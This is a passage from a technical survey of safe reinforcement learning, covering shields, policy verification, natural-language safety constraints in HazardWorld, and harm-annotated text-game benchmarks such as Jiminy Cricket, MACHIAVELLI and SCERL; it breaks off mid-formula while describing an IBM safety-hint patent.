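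Some rules depend on what the agent has already done. Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, handle these with a finite-state machine, which moves between a few states according to the events it registers. In a grid world based on Minecraft, touching lava normally sends the machine into a violation state that it can never leave. If the agent has first collected wood and taken it to a workbench, to build a bridge for instance, lava is safe. A rule of this kind could include the exception that an agent in a burning kitchen would need. The agent's own state s and the machine's state q together form the state it acts on, and the reward is

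R = r_N if the machine is in a violation state, and r_M otherwise,

where r_M is the ordinary task reward.

Omi and colleagues prove that if the reward after a violation (r_N) is lower than the task reward (r_M), an optimal policy has the highest possible probability of never breaking the rule. But they assume that r_M is the same at every step, though task rewards usually vary, and that an unsafe path earns r_N from its first step. Suppose a cautious policy earns 1 per step for ever, while a reckless one earns 10 per step for 20 steps, then breaks the rule and earns r_N = 0 from then on. With γ = 0.99, the cautious policy totals 100 and the reckless one 182, although r_N is lower than either task reward. If r_N is −10 instead, the reckless total is far below zero. The size of the penalty therefore matters, and in their tests with ViZDoom, a first-person shooter game, a larger penalty reduced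 violations during training.

One method trains the agent on simple rules first, such as never touching lava, and adds the exceptions later. When the state machine enters a state for the first time, the agent starts from the action values it learned in earlier machine states, so it already avoids lava. In a grid world, this gave about the same return as ordinary reinforcement learning, with far fewer violations. An agent trained only on the final, most complicated rule got a lower return and broke the rule more often than the staged agent. In ViZDoom, the staged method matched the ordinary agent's reward and had the fewest violations of the methods tested, though it still had some.

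Li and Shi's design rule for such penalties is to penalise the agent for what it does, never for what it fails to do. A shield that corrects the agent's proposed actions has to stay on, but Li and Shi report that the designer can phase out the penalties once the agent reliably complies.

### Shields that learn or extend their model

The main objection to shields is that somebody must supply a correct model and correct rules in advance. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this, but argue that if an action is safe in some states and unsafe in others, nobody can know when to allow it without at least an approximate model.

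In a simulator, software can derive the shield's model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for small grid worlds with a single function call, so users don't have to write or inspect the model themselves. No such function exists for a real kitchen. In a grid world with a slippery path beside lava, the program calculates the lowest achievable probability of ever touching the lava. The user sets a risk threshold for the shield, so the guarantee is probabilistic.

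Where there is no model to extract, an agent can learn one. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) tests a shield that, as Jin and colleagues describe it, runs the current policy in a learned model and intervenes if the predicted risk is above a threshold. The shield looked two or six steps ahead, depending on the task. After training, there were about a seventh as many violations with the shield as without it. The shield stayed off until the model had some data to learn from. In one grid world, it was off for the first 10 episodes and fully on only after 30. It therefore gives no protection in the early episodes, and its later protection depends on how accurate the learned model is.

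*Safe Reinforcement Learning In Black-Box Environments Via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that starts with no model, rules or cost signal. The agent first acts without protection, typically for several hundred episodes. The program labels an action in a given state unsafe if it ended the episode in failure, and safe if it reached a goal or was the first of an episode. A neural network then learns to place examples with the same label close together and those with different labels far apart. When the agent later proposes an action, the program finds the nearest stored examples and allows the action if at least K of them are safe. Otherwise it substitutes the highest-valued action that passes the test. If none passes, the original action goes ahead.

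This roughly halved violations during training compared with other safe exploration methods, at a similar reward. Bethell and colleagues also bound the probability of misclassifying an example by exp(−m²/2σ²), where m is the margin between the safe and unsafe groups and σ measures the noise in where the network places examples. When the margin is three times σ, the bound is about 1%. It assumes Gaussian noise and applies only to the classifier's errors, not to accidents. Another weakness is that an action gets no label if it makes a crash unavoidable several steps later. For the water tank, the program would learn from the last second before the overflow, but not from the decision to open the valve at 95 litres.

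The shield adapts by changing K, based on μ, the share of episodes that failed over a long window. K rises by one when the recent share of failures exceeds μ by more than √(μ(1−μ)), and falls by one when it is below μ by more than that amount. With μ = 0.1, K rises only if over 40% of recent episodes fail. K can fall only if μ is above 0.5, because the recent share cannot be negative. When fewer than half of the episodes in the long window fail, the shield can therefore become stricter but not more permissive.

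When a shield that learns from experience blocks a safe action, it also prevents the agent from finding out that the action is safe. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its shield continuously from new data, so it must also consider exploring beyond the actions the shield allows. It reports a resulting trade-off between safety and exploration.

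Jin and colleagues keep the hard guarantee in environments that have changed since training. They assume access to a model of the safety-relevant behaviour and a safe fallback controller. Before each move, their program checks whether the agent's preferred actions stay safe for the next N steps. If they don't, it copies the action values for nearby cells and updates the copy through short simulations in which the shield corrects every unsafe move. The agent uses the updated copy to choose an action, and the shield checks that choice too.

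In one test, new obstacles blocked the route the agent had learned. A plain shield that replaced unsafe moves with "stop" prevented collisions but left the agent stuck. With N = 0, the new method got caught in a loop. With N = 1, the agent reached the goal in about 6% more steps than the shortest route needs, and with N = 2 in about 5% more, while computing time rose from 1.2 to 1.8 seconds per step. In another maze, a gate stayed closed until the third step, and the plain shield did best because it waited there. Moving obstacles would be harder, because a shield with a hard guarantee would have to avoid every cell an obstacle could reach. Jin and colleagues calculate that an obstacle that moves one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of their grids.

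### Verification and graded costs

A designer can also seek a guarantee for the finished policy instead of for each action. A verifier tries to prove that the policy cannot violate a safety constraint, and if the proof fails, it can return a counterexample, a case in which the policy violates the constraint. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses these counterexamples to fine-tune the failed policy, instead of training a new one and hoping that it passes. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the mean number of steps verified as safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, and two rounds with counterexamples achieved as much as ten without them. On MountainCarContinuous, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the method turned an unsafe policy into a safe one in 53 of 60 runs. The proof covers only the conditions the verifier checked, and it doesn't cover accidents during training.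 On CartPole, it still covered only a limited number of steps after the policy had improved.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes verification methods that compute the whole set of inputs for which a policy network chooses an unsafe action, rather than only individual counterexamples. A designer can then collect more data, retrain the policy or add protection for those inputs.

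An all-or-nothing cost has the same weakness as a bare pass or fail, because it records a collision but not how close the agent came to one. Benchmarks still use both all-or-nothing and graded costs. *CRAX* (2026), for example, assigns a fixed cost for breaking a speed limit and a growing one for rising above a height limit. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), the robot incurs a cost once it comes within a danger distance of an obstacle, and the episode ends at a shorter collision distance. The robot can therefore learn to keep its distance before it hits anything. Verification after training then deals with uncertainty that the training left out.

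Penalising near misses also changes the constraint, because their costs now count towards the budget. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) avoids this without verification. It spreads the cost of each recorded episode over its steps while keeping the total the same. If a four-step episode has a cost of 1 at the end, the steps might carry 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 instead. Because every total is unchanged, the same policies stay within the budget. The agent gets more information about which steps led to the harm, but the limit still applies only to the average cost.

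### Writing the rules

A system that learns a model or verifies a policy still needs a definition of what counts as unsafe. Nikonova and colleagues wrote their rules by hand for each game, which they describe as cumbersome. They also learned a rule for Crossroad by training a simple classifier to label predicted states as safe or unsafe, and it did almost as well as the handwritten rules. Spieker suggests starting with a rough set of constraints and refining it from failures in a simulator.

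Learning rules from failures is reasonable in a simulator but harder to justify elsewhere. Someone must still define the terms the rules use, such as "close" and "north" in Crossroad or "lava" in the Minecraft grid. Many safety rules already exist as ordinary sentences, but these sentences don't define their terms.

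## Safety constraints written in ordinary language

Most people can write a rule such as "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water". As a formula, the same rule is

Σ_t 1[s_t is lava] · 1[no earlier state is water] = 0,

where each bracket counts as 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The sum is the number of steps the agent takes on lava before it first reaches water, and the rule requires that number to be zero. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, which appeared at a conference in 2021, use this pair to explain why they wanted agents to learn from sentences. The owner of a household robot could write the sentence but probably not the formula. The argument is still current: Wang, Fang and colleagues, in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, call hand-written cost functions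 tedious and error-prone when there are many constraints and they often change.

Yang and colleagues also wanted an agent that could reuse what it had learned about constraints in a new task. Earlier methods train a single policy on both the task and the constraint, so a new task means training again from scratch, even if the constraint is the same. Constraints are easier to reuse than the kind of advice Maclin and Shavlik used, because "move east" is good advice only for some goals, while "stay off the lava" makes sense whatever the agent is trying to collect.

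### The HazardWorld benchmark

No existing benchmark tested whether agents obey written constraints, so Yang and colleagues built one, HazardWorld. In its grid version, the agent moves up, down, left or right on a 13-by-13 map and observes a 7-by-7 area around it. It collects a ball, a box and a key, worth 1, 2 and 3 points. Lava, water and grass lie scattered over the map, and each episode comes with one sentence that makes some of these cells unsafe. Each violation costs 1. There are three types of constraint:

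| Type | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Budgetary | How often the agent may enter a kind of cell | "The water should only be stepped on a max of 5 times." |
| Relational | How close the agent may come to a hazard | "Water will hurt you if you are two steps or less from them." |
| Sequential | What the agent may do after an earlier event | "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass." |

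A second version uses a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without bumping into obstacles, some of which move. It receives 109 numbers, including its position, its speed and distances to nearby objects.

The sentences came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw a picture of the map and the details of one rule, such as "Dangerous Block: lava" and "Number of Times: 5", and had to explain the situation to a friend. A student then removed unusable answers, such as "good" and "asdf". This produced 984 sentences for the grid and 2,381 for the robot, and the whole collection cost about $1,500.

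The workers chose their own words, so the sentences vary a lot. One worker turned a limit of five steps on lava into a story about special shoes. Other sentences are ambiguous. "You can get in lava, but only once" is in the budgetary group, while "Avoid lava since you can only walk on it once" opens a sentence in the sequential group. The rule the worker received determines the group, but a reader can't always infer that rule from the sentence alone.

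### From a sentence to a map of hazards

Yang and colleagues' agent, POLCO, consists of two neural networks. One of them, the constraint interpreter, receives the written constraint and the current observation, and predicts where the forbidden things are and how many violations the constraint allows.

The interpreter first reads the sentence one word at a time with an LSTM, a type of network that carries information forward from earlier words. The LSTM turns the sentence into a list of five numbers. The interpreter attaches a copy of this list to each of the 49 cells in the observation, next to the three numbers that describe what the cell contains. Further layers turn the combined numbers into a map with a 1 in each cell that holds something forbidden and a 0 elsewhere. Yang and colleagues call the map a constraint mask, but it doesn't remove any actions. For the sentence about the shoes,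 it should mark the lava cells but not the water or grass.

A separate LSTM reads the same sentence and predicts the budget, which should be 5 here. Sequential constraints also depend on where the agent has been, so for these the interpreter has another LSTM that tracks past observations. After the agent has walked on grass, the map should start to mark water.

The second network, the policy network, chooses the action. Its inputs are the observation, the map, the predicted budget and a second map of the remaining budget. Each forbidden cell in the second map holds the number of violations so far minus the budget. If the agent may step on lava five times and has done so three times, each lava cell in view holds −2. As in the *SCPO* example, the agent doesn't have to guess when to stop.

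The interpreter's map gives the agent added information, and the program also uses it to decide when to assign costs during training. If the interpreter misses a lava cell, the agent gets no warning and incurs no cost for stepping there, so the running total of costs stays too low.

### Training the interpreter before the policy

Training has two stages. In the first, an agent that moves at random explores the maps. The program uses the true cost function to work out which cells the sentence forbids, and trains the interpreter to reproduce that map. If y is the correct label for a cell and ŷ is the predicted probability that the cell is forbidden, the loss for that cell is

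−[ y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ) ].

For a forbidden cell, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The loss for the budget is the squared difference between the predicted and true numbers. This stage used 5,000 episodes of up to 200 steps each. The random agent can step onto lava in these episodes, so the interpreter learns about hazards partly from violations.

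In the second stage, the program trains the policy network, taking all costs from the trained interpreter instead of the true cost function. Yang and colleagues also tried training both networks at once, but found that the policy then adapts to maps and budgets that are still wrong.

### Improving the policy and projecting it back

For the second stage they used PCPO, an algorithm that some of them had developed earlier in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020). PCPO replaces the Lagrange multiplier with two steps that it repeats at every update.

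The first step ignores cost and changes the policy slightly to increase the expected reward. The change is limited by requiring the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the old and new policies give to each action, to be at most a small number δ.

The second step checks the cost. If the changed policy would exceed the budget d, the algorithm replaces it with the closest policy that would not. This is the projection. Let θ_k be the network's parameters before the update and θ' the parameters after the first step. If ordinary straight-line distance decides which policy is closest, the new parameters are

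θ_{k+1} = θ' − max(0, [a·(θ' − θ_k) + b] / (a·a)) a.

Here b = J_C(π_k) − d is the amount by which the old policy exceeds the budget, and a is the gradient of the cost, which measures how fast the cost rises with each parameter. The expression in square brackets therefore estimates how far over budget the changed policy would be. If it is negative, the second step does nothing.

The policy in the stove game has one parameter, the probability p that the agent leaves while the stove is on. Its average value is 5p + 3(1 − p), its average cost is p, and the budget is 0.5. Suppose the first step of each update can change p by at most 0.2. From p = 0.4, it raises p to 0.6, which is 0.1 over budget, so the projection lowers p to 0.5. The next update raises p to 0.7 and returns it to 0.5. This is the best value for this budget, and the policy stays there instead of alternating as it did with λ.

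The closest earlier method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), searches for a policy that is both near the old one and within budget. From p = 0.9, it can lower p only to 0.7 in one update, so no policy meets both conditions. CPO must then use its updates only to lower the cost. PCPO raises p to 1, its maximum, and projects it to 0.5 in the same update.

The projection is exact here because the cost is a straight line in p. In a neural network the cost is curved, and the estimate is good only for small changes. The paper therefore also gives a worst case. If the old policy is within budget and the projection uses KL divergence, the cost of the new one satisfies

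J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.0001, the step size in the paper's experiments, the last term is about 140ε. Even if ε is only 0.1, the cost could exceed the budget by 14, so the guarantee is weak. In HazardWorld it disappears altogether, because Yang and colleagues don't discount costs there, and γ = 1 makes the last term infinite.

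The experimental evidence for PCPO is stronger. The experiments covered two movement tasks with safety limits and two traffic-control tasks with fairness limits, such as how long a light may stay red. On average, PCPO had over 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15% more reward than the best earlier methods. It was the only algorithm that learned to satisfy the constraints in every task, though it still exceeded the limits slightly in the traffic tasks, where the straight-line estimate was less accurate. A method that adjusted λ during training had fluctuating costs, and a good fixed λ was again hard to find.

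*CSPO* (2026) points out that PCPO enforces the constraint only after the reward step. The intermediate policy is never run, so it can't cause an accident, but the projection may undo some of the reward gained in the first step.

### How the agent compared with simpler ones

Yang and colleagues tested the language agent on a changed task. The key, worth 3 points in training, was now worth −3, and the maps and sentences were new. The policy could keep learning, but the interpreter stayed fixed and the environment no longer supplied costs.

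They compared POLCO with three other agents. The first, constraint fusion, feeds the sentence and the observation into one network, which chooses an action without a map or a predicted budget. It is trained with PCPO and has nearly as many parameters as POLCO. The second uses the same network but is trained with TRPO, which amounts to PCPO's first step alone and so ignores the constraint. The third moves at random. They measured safety by the cost in excess of the budget, max(0, J_C − d), so an agent permitted five steps on lava still gets a perfect score if it takes all five.

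Yang and colleagues report rewards up to 11 times higher and violations up to 1.8 times lower for POLCO than for the other agents, but they don't specify which agent or task these figures come from. The elevenfold difference may reflect a weak comparison more than POLCO's performance, because constraint fusion with PCPO mostly failed to collect much reward in the new task, so even a modest reward would be many times larger.

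The overall pattern is more convincing. In the grid, POLCO earned more reward and had fewer excess violations than the other agents for all three types of constraint. It also did better when several constraints applied at once, although it had trained with only one at a time, because the program could add the maps together. The robot results were less uniform. When the budget was zero, the agent that ignored constraints earned the most reward but also had very many violations. The random agent had few violations, but only because it hardly moved. POLCO gave a better combination of reward and safety in most cases.

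Part of POLCO's advantage may come from its training labels. Its interpreter was trained on a correct label for every cell, while constraint fusion had to learn from rewards and costs alone which cells a sentence referred to. The experiments therefore don't separate the benefit of using two networks from the benefit of the labels.

Another test removed parts of the agent and gave it the true map and budget to rule out interpreter errors. Without the map, excess violations were 67% higher, but the absolute difference may have been small because the full agent's excess was close to zero.

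Yang and colleagues consider HazardWorld far from solved. They say the hardest parts are long observations, complicated sentences, and tasks that need planning or memory.

### Errors in the benchmark's own rules

Some of the scores also need caution because the original HazardWorld code had faults. Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) later found several when they adapted HazardWorld for language models in *Behavior Cue Reasoning*. For relational constraints, the code recorded a violation only when the agent stepped onto the hazard. An agent told to stay more than two steps from water could walk right beside it without penalty, and a required distance of two had the same effect as a distance of one.

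"Not before" rules had a different fault. The ban on lava should have ended once the agent visited the water, but it stayed in force. Cui and colleagues advise caution with earlier results for such rules. They also found that on large grids the constraint often did not affect the best route, so an agent could obey it without understanding the sentence.

If Yang and colleagues ran their experiments on this code, their grid results for relational constraints measure how well agents avoided stepping on hazards, not how well they kept their distance from them.

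### The need for a ground-truth cost

POLCO depends on programs that somebody has to write, such as that distance check. In the first stage of training, the interpreter learns from a ground-truth cost that the environment has to supply for every sentence. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, describe the method as not requiring a ground-truth cost, but only the policy is trained without one. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Trajectory*, object that somebody has to label the hazardous items in every observation.

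A simulator can supply these labels, but in a real kitchen a person would have to mark the stove in thousands of observations and decide each time whether leaving was allowed. The interpreter could then handle new sentences about the stove, but a sentence about a leaking pipe would require new labels.

Yang and colleagues collected their sentences in a way that hides this difficulty. Each worker started from a rule that the program could already check and put it into words, so every sentence came with its correct interpretation. The test sentences were new, but they expressed rules from the same set as in training. The results are therefore evidence that an agent can understand new wordings of familiar rules, but they don't show that it can follow a rule nobody has programmed. A designer still has to write the rules as formulas before the robot's owner can state them in ordinary language.

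Yang and colleagues suggest training the interpreter without explicit labels as future work. Later methods estimate costs from the constraint's text instead of using the ground-truth cost.

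## Text games that supply common sense and record unsafe actions

In HazardWorld, somebody had to label which map cells the word "lava" referred to. Linking words to objects is easier in a text game, where the game describes each room in sentences and the agent replies with short commands such as "take the apple". Stored knowledge about apples is also in words, so a program can compare it directly with the room's description, without first learning to recognise an apple in a picture.

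Text games can also keep an exact record of what is happening. *TextWorld* (2018), a system for building such games, represents the state as a set of logical facts that are currently true and uses stored rules to define what is possible. For example, the state could include at(player, kitchen) and on(stove). A program that counts unsafe actions can then check whether the stove is on, and the agent can make mistakes without hurting anyone.

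### Looking up facts in ConceptNet

*Text-based RL Agents with Commonsense Knowledge* (Murugesan, Atzeni and colleagues, 2020) presents TextWorld Commonsense, a set of games about tidying a house, built with TextWorld. Objects start in random places, and the agent earns a point for each one it puts where it belongs. The game doesn't state where objects belong, but the agent can find out by trial and error or use ConceptNet, a public graph of everyday knowledge with links such as apple → AtLocation → refrigerator.

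The correct locations came from vocabulary pages for learners of English, so the agent couldn't look up all the answers in ConceptNet. Human judges agreed with these locations in 669 of 700 judgments. They also accepted 47 of 300 locations that the game treats as wrong, which Murugesan and colleagues had chosen to resemble the right ones. The game therefore doesn't reward some sensible choices.

At each step, the program extracts the noun phrases from the observation and matches them to ConceptNet's concepts by comparing strings of text. It adds the matches to those from earlier steps and retrieves links in one of three ways:

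- It keeps every direct link between the concepts found so far.
- It keeps only direct links between objects and containers, treating what the agent is carrying as objects and everything else as containers.
- It adds all of each concept's neighbours in ConceptNet, including things the game has not mentioned.

Keeping only the links between objects and containers worked best. A neural network then represents each concept as a list of numbers, which it adjusts according to the concepts linked to it. For each available action a, the network calculates g_a, a weighted average of these lists that gives more weight to the concepts relevant to that action. The probability of the action is

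p(a) = softmax( F(s, g_a, a) ),

where s summarises the observations so far, F is a small network, and softmax turns the scores of all the actions into probabilities. The agent takes the most probable action. The retrieved facts therefore work like a safety hint.

Finding the right fact in ConceptNet is harder than matching the words. About 86% of the things in the games match exactly one ConceptNet concept, but only 12.2% of the required pairs of object and location are joined by a single link. To get from "cap" to "hat rack", a program has to go through "head" and "hat". Adjectives matter too, because dirty underpants belong in the washing machine, not the drier.

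### What the graph added

Easy games have one object, medium games two or three, and hard games six or seven, sometimes in two rooms. The table shows the share of available points each agent earned and the average number of steps it took, out of a maximum of 50. Some agents used Numberbatch, a set of word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) trained partly on ConceptNet.

| Player | Easy | Medium | Hard |
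|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.86 in 17.6 steps | 0.74 in 38.0 | 0.54 in 49.2 |
| Text and graph | 0.89 in 14.2 | 0.78 in 34.7 | 0.51 in 48.5 |
| Text with Numberbatch | 0.96 in 11.8 | 0.85 in 27.1 | 0.57 in 44.2 |
| Numberbatch and graph | 0.93 in 14.4 | 0.87 in 25.1 | 0.45 in 43.3 |
| People | 1.00 in 2.1 | 1.00 in 5.3 | 1.00 in 15.0 |

Common sense helped in the easy and medium games, but most of the gain seems to have come from the Numberbatch word vectors. Once an agent had these, adding the graph made little difference in medium games and lowered the score in hard ones. The short results table in the code repository, IBM's *TextWorld Commonsense (TWC)*, doesn't separate the two effects, because it compares the text-only agent with the one that has both Numberbatch and the graph.

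The agent with Numberbatch scored lower with the graph (0.71) than without it (0.80) in medium games with new objects, even though the graph should be most useful for objects that the agent never handled in training. The text-only agent scored 0.56 with the graph and 0.52 without it.

Poor retrieval is part of the explanation. When Murugesan and colleagues selected the links by hand, the agent that used both text and graph improved its score in medium games from 0.78 to 0.88. In a separate kitchen game, an agent that received the whole graph at the start did worse than one whose graph grew as it came across objects. *Enhancing Text-based Reinforcement Learning Agents with Commonsense Knowledge* (2020), an earlier paper from the same project, also reports that too much knowledge can overwhelm an agent.

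These results are about efficiency, not safety. An agent that leaves a wet skirt on the stove doesn't earn the point for hanging it on the clothesline, but the game neither records a hazard nor applies a penalty.

### Marking harm in old adventure games

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) added annotations of harm to 25 text adventures by Infocom, a 1980s games company. The games' own scores are a poor guide to harm. One game awards 3 points for squeezing a lizard to death. Torturing a princess loses 10 points, but so does searching a pile of leaves. In walkthroughs written by expert players, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were annotated as immoral.

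To make the annotations, a group of students learned the games' programming language and spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of code. They marked each place where something morally relevant could happen. When the game reaches a marked place and the right conditions hold, it prints an identifier, which a program uses to look up the label. The label therefore depends on what happens in the game, not just on how the agent words its command.

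Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the agent or others, and its degree of seriousness from 1 to 3. For harm to others, killing a person is 3, theft is 2 and trespassing is 1. An unsuccessful attempt is rated one degree lower, with a minimum of 1. "Bad" means that the action has a bad side, even if something else outweighs it, so breaking a window to rescue somebody could still count as bad. Two annotators who independently labelled 42 scenarios agreed on the broad category every time and on the degree 95% of the time.

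The main measure, Immorality, adds up the degree of each harm the agent does to others in an episode. One murder therefore counts as much as three acts of trespassing. Hendrycks and colleagues note that other researchers could weight the degrees differently.

### A penalty at the moment of choice

The annotations are for evaluation only, so the agent needs another source of moral knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues used RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, which they trained further to judge short everyday scenarios. A second language model, GPT-2, proposes commands, and Q-learning estimates their values. The program turns each command into a sentence, such as "I take the watch.", and RoBERTa gives it a score f(a) for how immoral it is. The program then lowers the value of any command whose score is above a threshold τ:

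Q'(c, a) = Q(c, a) − λ · 1[f(a) > τ].

Here c is the text available to the agent. The weight λ (γ in the paper) was 10 in all experiments.

This is the same calculation as in the stove game, value minus λ times cost, with a cost of 1 for each flagged command. Stored knowledge thus already acts as a cost when the agent chooses a command. Unlike in a CMDP, λ is fixed and there is no budget. The game's reward stays the same.

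A weight of 10 is close to a ban. The agent chooses each command with a probability proportional to e^Q'. If two commands have the same value and the program flags one of them, the agent picks the flagged one about once in 22,000 choices. Unlike a true mask, the penalty still leaves a flagged command as the most likely choice if its value is more than 10 above every alternative's. If the program flags every command, subtracting 10 from every value leaves the probabilities unchanged.

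Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier flagged 10% of harmless commands in a test set. They also tried subtracting 10 · f(a) without a threshold, so that a harmless command with a score of 0.2 lost 2 points. The agents then made less progress and did more harm than with the threshold.

A more basic weakness is that the classifier receives the command without the situation. It gives "I leave the kitchen." the same score whether the stove is on or off, so this method can't penalise the agent for leaving with the stove on without also penalising it for leaving with the stove off.

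### How far harm fell

The table gives averages over the 25 games. In the tests with a reward penalty, the program subtracted 0.5 from the reward after each immoral action instead of lowering the action's value beforehand. Two of the tests replaced the classifier with the true annotations.

| Agent | Immorality per episode | Share of the game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3.13 | 3.68% |
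| Value penalty, classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Value penalty, true annotations | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Reward penalty, classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Reward penalty, true annotations | 1.26 | 3.64% |

With the classifier, the value penalty reduced Immorality by 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90, and the score hardly changed. The paper's text gives the reduction as 64%, which is roughly the decrease divided by 1.90 instead of 3.13. It also reports less harm in 23 of the 25 games, but its per-game results show 22.

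The agent with the value penalty also did less harm throughout training. The classifier had already learned that murder is bad, so the agent didn't have to commit one to learn this. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a reward penalty can take an action's consequences into account because it is applied afterward. Their comparison doesn't settle which type of penalty is better, since the two differed greatly in size (0.5 and 10).

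The value penalty worked almost perfectly with the true annotations, so the main weakness was the classifier. On commands proposed along the expert walkthroughs, the classifier scored a randomly chosen immoral command higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The small loss of score is weak evidence that agents can avoid harm without giving up many points, because the agents completed less than 4% of the games with or without a penalty. The expert walkthroughs, which finish the games, had an average Immorality of 14.12, and some of the harmful actions in them earned points. An agent that gets stuck early will rarely have to choose between earning points and avoiding harm.

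### Agents that get further

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar value penalty on agents that make more progress. It used ten games from MACHIAVELLI, a later collection of 134 text games with labels for unethical behaviour. Without a penalty, the agent earned 29.7% of the available points and committed 62% more violations than an agent that chose at random. Training with the penalty reduced this excess to 6%, and the agent still earned 27.7% of the points. This is better evidence that a value penalty can prevent a lot of harm while lowering the score only slightly.

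Their own method leaves a trained agent unchanged and mixes its action probabilities with those from a classifier:

π(a) = (1 − α) P_agent(a) + α P_classifier(a).

This avoids retraining, but the agent loses many more points. With α = 0.5, total violations fell to the level of the random agent, but the agent earned only 15.6% of the points. This happens because choosing from the mixture is the same as tossing a coin at each step to decide whether the classifier chooses, even when every option is harmless. A value penalty changes the choice only when the program flags something.

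With α = 1, the agent earned about as many points as the random agent. But each of these agents targeted a single type of violation and could reduce it sharply. When the target was killing, the killing score fell from 162 to 50, on a scale where the random agent scores 100. The value penalty during training reduced it only to 102.

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the same 25 Infocom games, without a harm penalty. Each model played for up to 500 steps, with and without the games' original hint booklets. GPT-5 passed 37.8% of the checkpoints without the booklets and 70.0% with them, while its average harm score rose from 17.2 to 21.8. All twelve models in the main comparison got further with the booklets, and nine of them also did more harm. But more progress doesn't have to mean more harm. With the booklets, Grok 4 and o3 both passed about 61% of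 the checkpoints, but Grok 4's harm score was 31.4 and o3's was 17.2.

### Logical rules for physical hazards

Moral labels cover theft and cruelty better than they cover physical hazards such as a stove left on. *SCERL*, a benchmark that Hoang, Ratnakar and colleagues presented at a 2022 workshop, concentrates on physical safety. It provides 20 sample games built on new logical rules for physical hazards, and a monitor that records violations. A generator can produce more games, along with measures of the type of safety problem and its difficulty. The problems covered, according to IBM's project page, include negative side effects (damage unrelated to the agent's goal), scalable oversight (supervising more behaviour than people can check) and safe exploration (learning without accidents).

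For the kitchen, a rule of this kind could be

at(player, kitchen) ∧ on(stove) ∧ action = leave → violation.

A game engine that stores these facts can check the rule exactly. Unlike the moral classifier, the rule accounts for the situation, so leaving is a violation only when the stove is on.

The three sets of games would treat the stove differently:

| Games | What counts as a violation | Leaving the stove on |
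|---|---|---|
| TextWorld Commonsense | Nothing, though a misplaced object earns no point | Not recorded |
| Jiminy Cricket | An event marked as bad for others, with a degree from 1 to 3 | Counts if the annotators marked it as a risk to others |
| SCERL | Breaking a rule about a physical hazard | Counts if a rule covers it |

A low count of unsafe actions in one set of games is weak evidence about the count in another. An agent that steals treasure raises its Immorality score without creating any physical hazard. An agent that burns only itself doesn't raise that score, because Immorality excludes harm to the agent, which Jiminy Cricket labels separately.

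Generated games can vary the rooms and objects, but someone still has to write the rules that define a violation, as in HazardWorld. A monitor also only counts violations. *Graphical modeling for dynamic safety hints generalisation for safe deep reinforcement learning* tests a hint generator, meant to help the agent avoid violations, in text-based safety games.

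## Safety hints drawn from a graph of hazards

That hint generator comes from IBM researchers, who store hazards in a graph called a safety concept-net and produce hints from it while the agent plays. IBM has also applied for a patent on a larger system, in which the hints lead to a cost. Yang and colleagues needed a ground-truth cost to teach their interpreter which cells a sentence made unsafe, but the claims in IBM's application include no such training. Instead, a program looks for hazards in the graph and derives a remedy from word meanings, going from "on" to "off" and then to "turn off stove".

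IBM filed the patent application, number 18/360,633, on 27 July 2023. Prosecution Insights' *Textually Guided Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reproduces a patent examiner's review of its 20 claims, the statements that define what IBM wants exclusive rights to. The claims describe the steps in general terms and give no example, so the kitchen example below is added for illustration.

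### From a lit stove to a hint

The system keeps a textual model of what is currently true in the environment. In a text game, this could be the list of facts that TextWorld already stores, such as at(player, kitchen), on(stove) and red(apple).

The safety knowledge is in a separate structure, the Safety Concept Net Graph. Claim 5 describes its contents as "generic safety knowledge of entities and expected safety interactions in the environment". For the kitchen, the graph could have nodes for "stove" and "on", joined by an edge that means "unsafe when left". Because the knowledge is generic, one entry should serve every kitchen in every game. The claims don't specify who builds the graph or from what sources.

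Earlier text-game agents also used graphs, but for another purpose. In *Playing Text-Adventure Games with Graph-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ammanabrolu and Riedl (2018) had an agent build a graph of the game while it explored. The graph narrowed down the actions worth considering, and the agent learned faster than the alternatives they tested. Because that graph contains only what the agent has already found, it can't help the agent avoid a hazard it has never met, whereas IBM's graph exists before the first move.

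At each step, the program picks out the entities of interest, which are the things in the current state that the safety graph covers. Here it keeps the stove and ignores the apple. It then takes each entity's attribute, in this case "on", and tests whether the attribute is close in meaning to any node or edge of the graph. A common way to measure closeness is to represent each word as a vector and calculate

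sim(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

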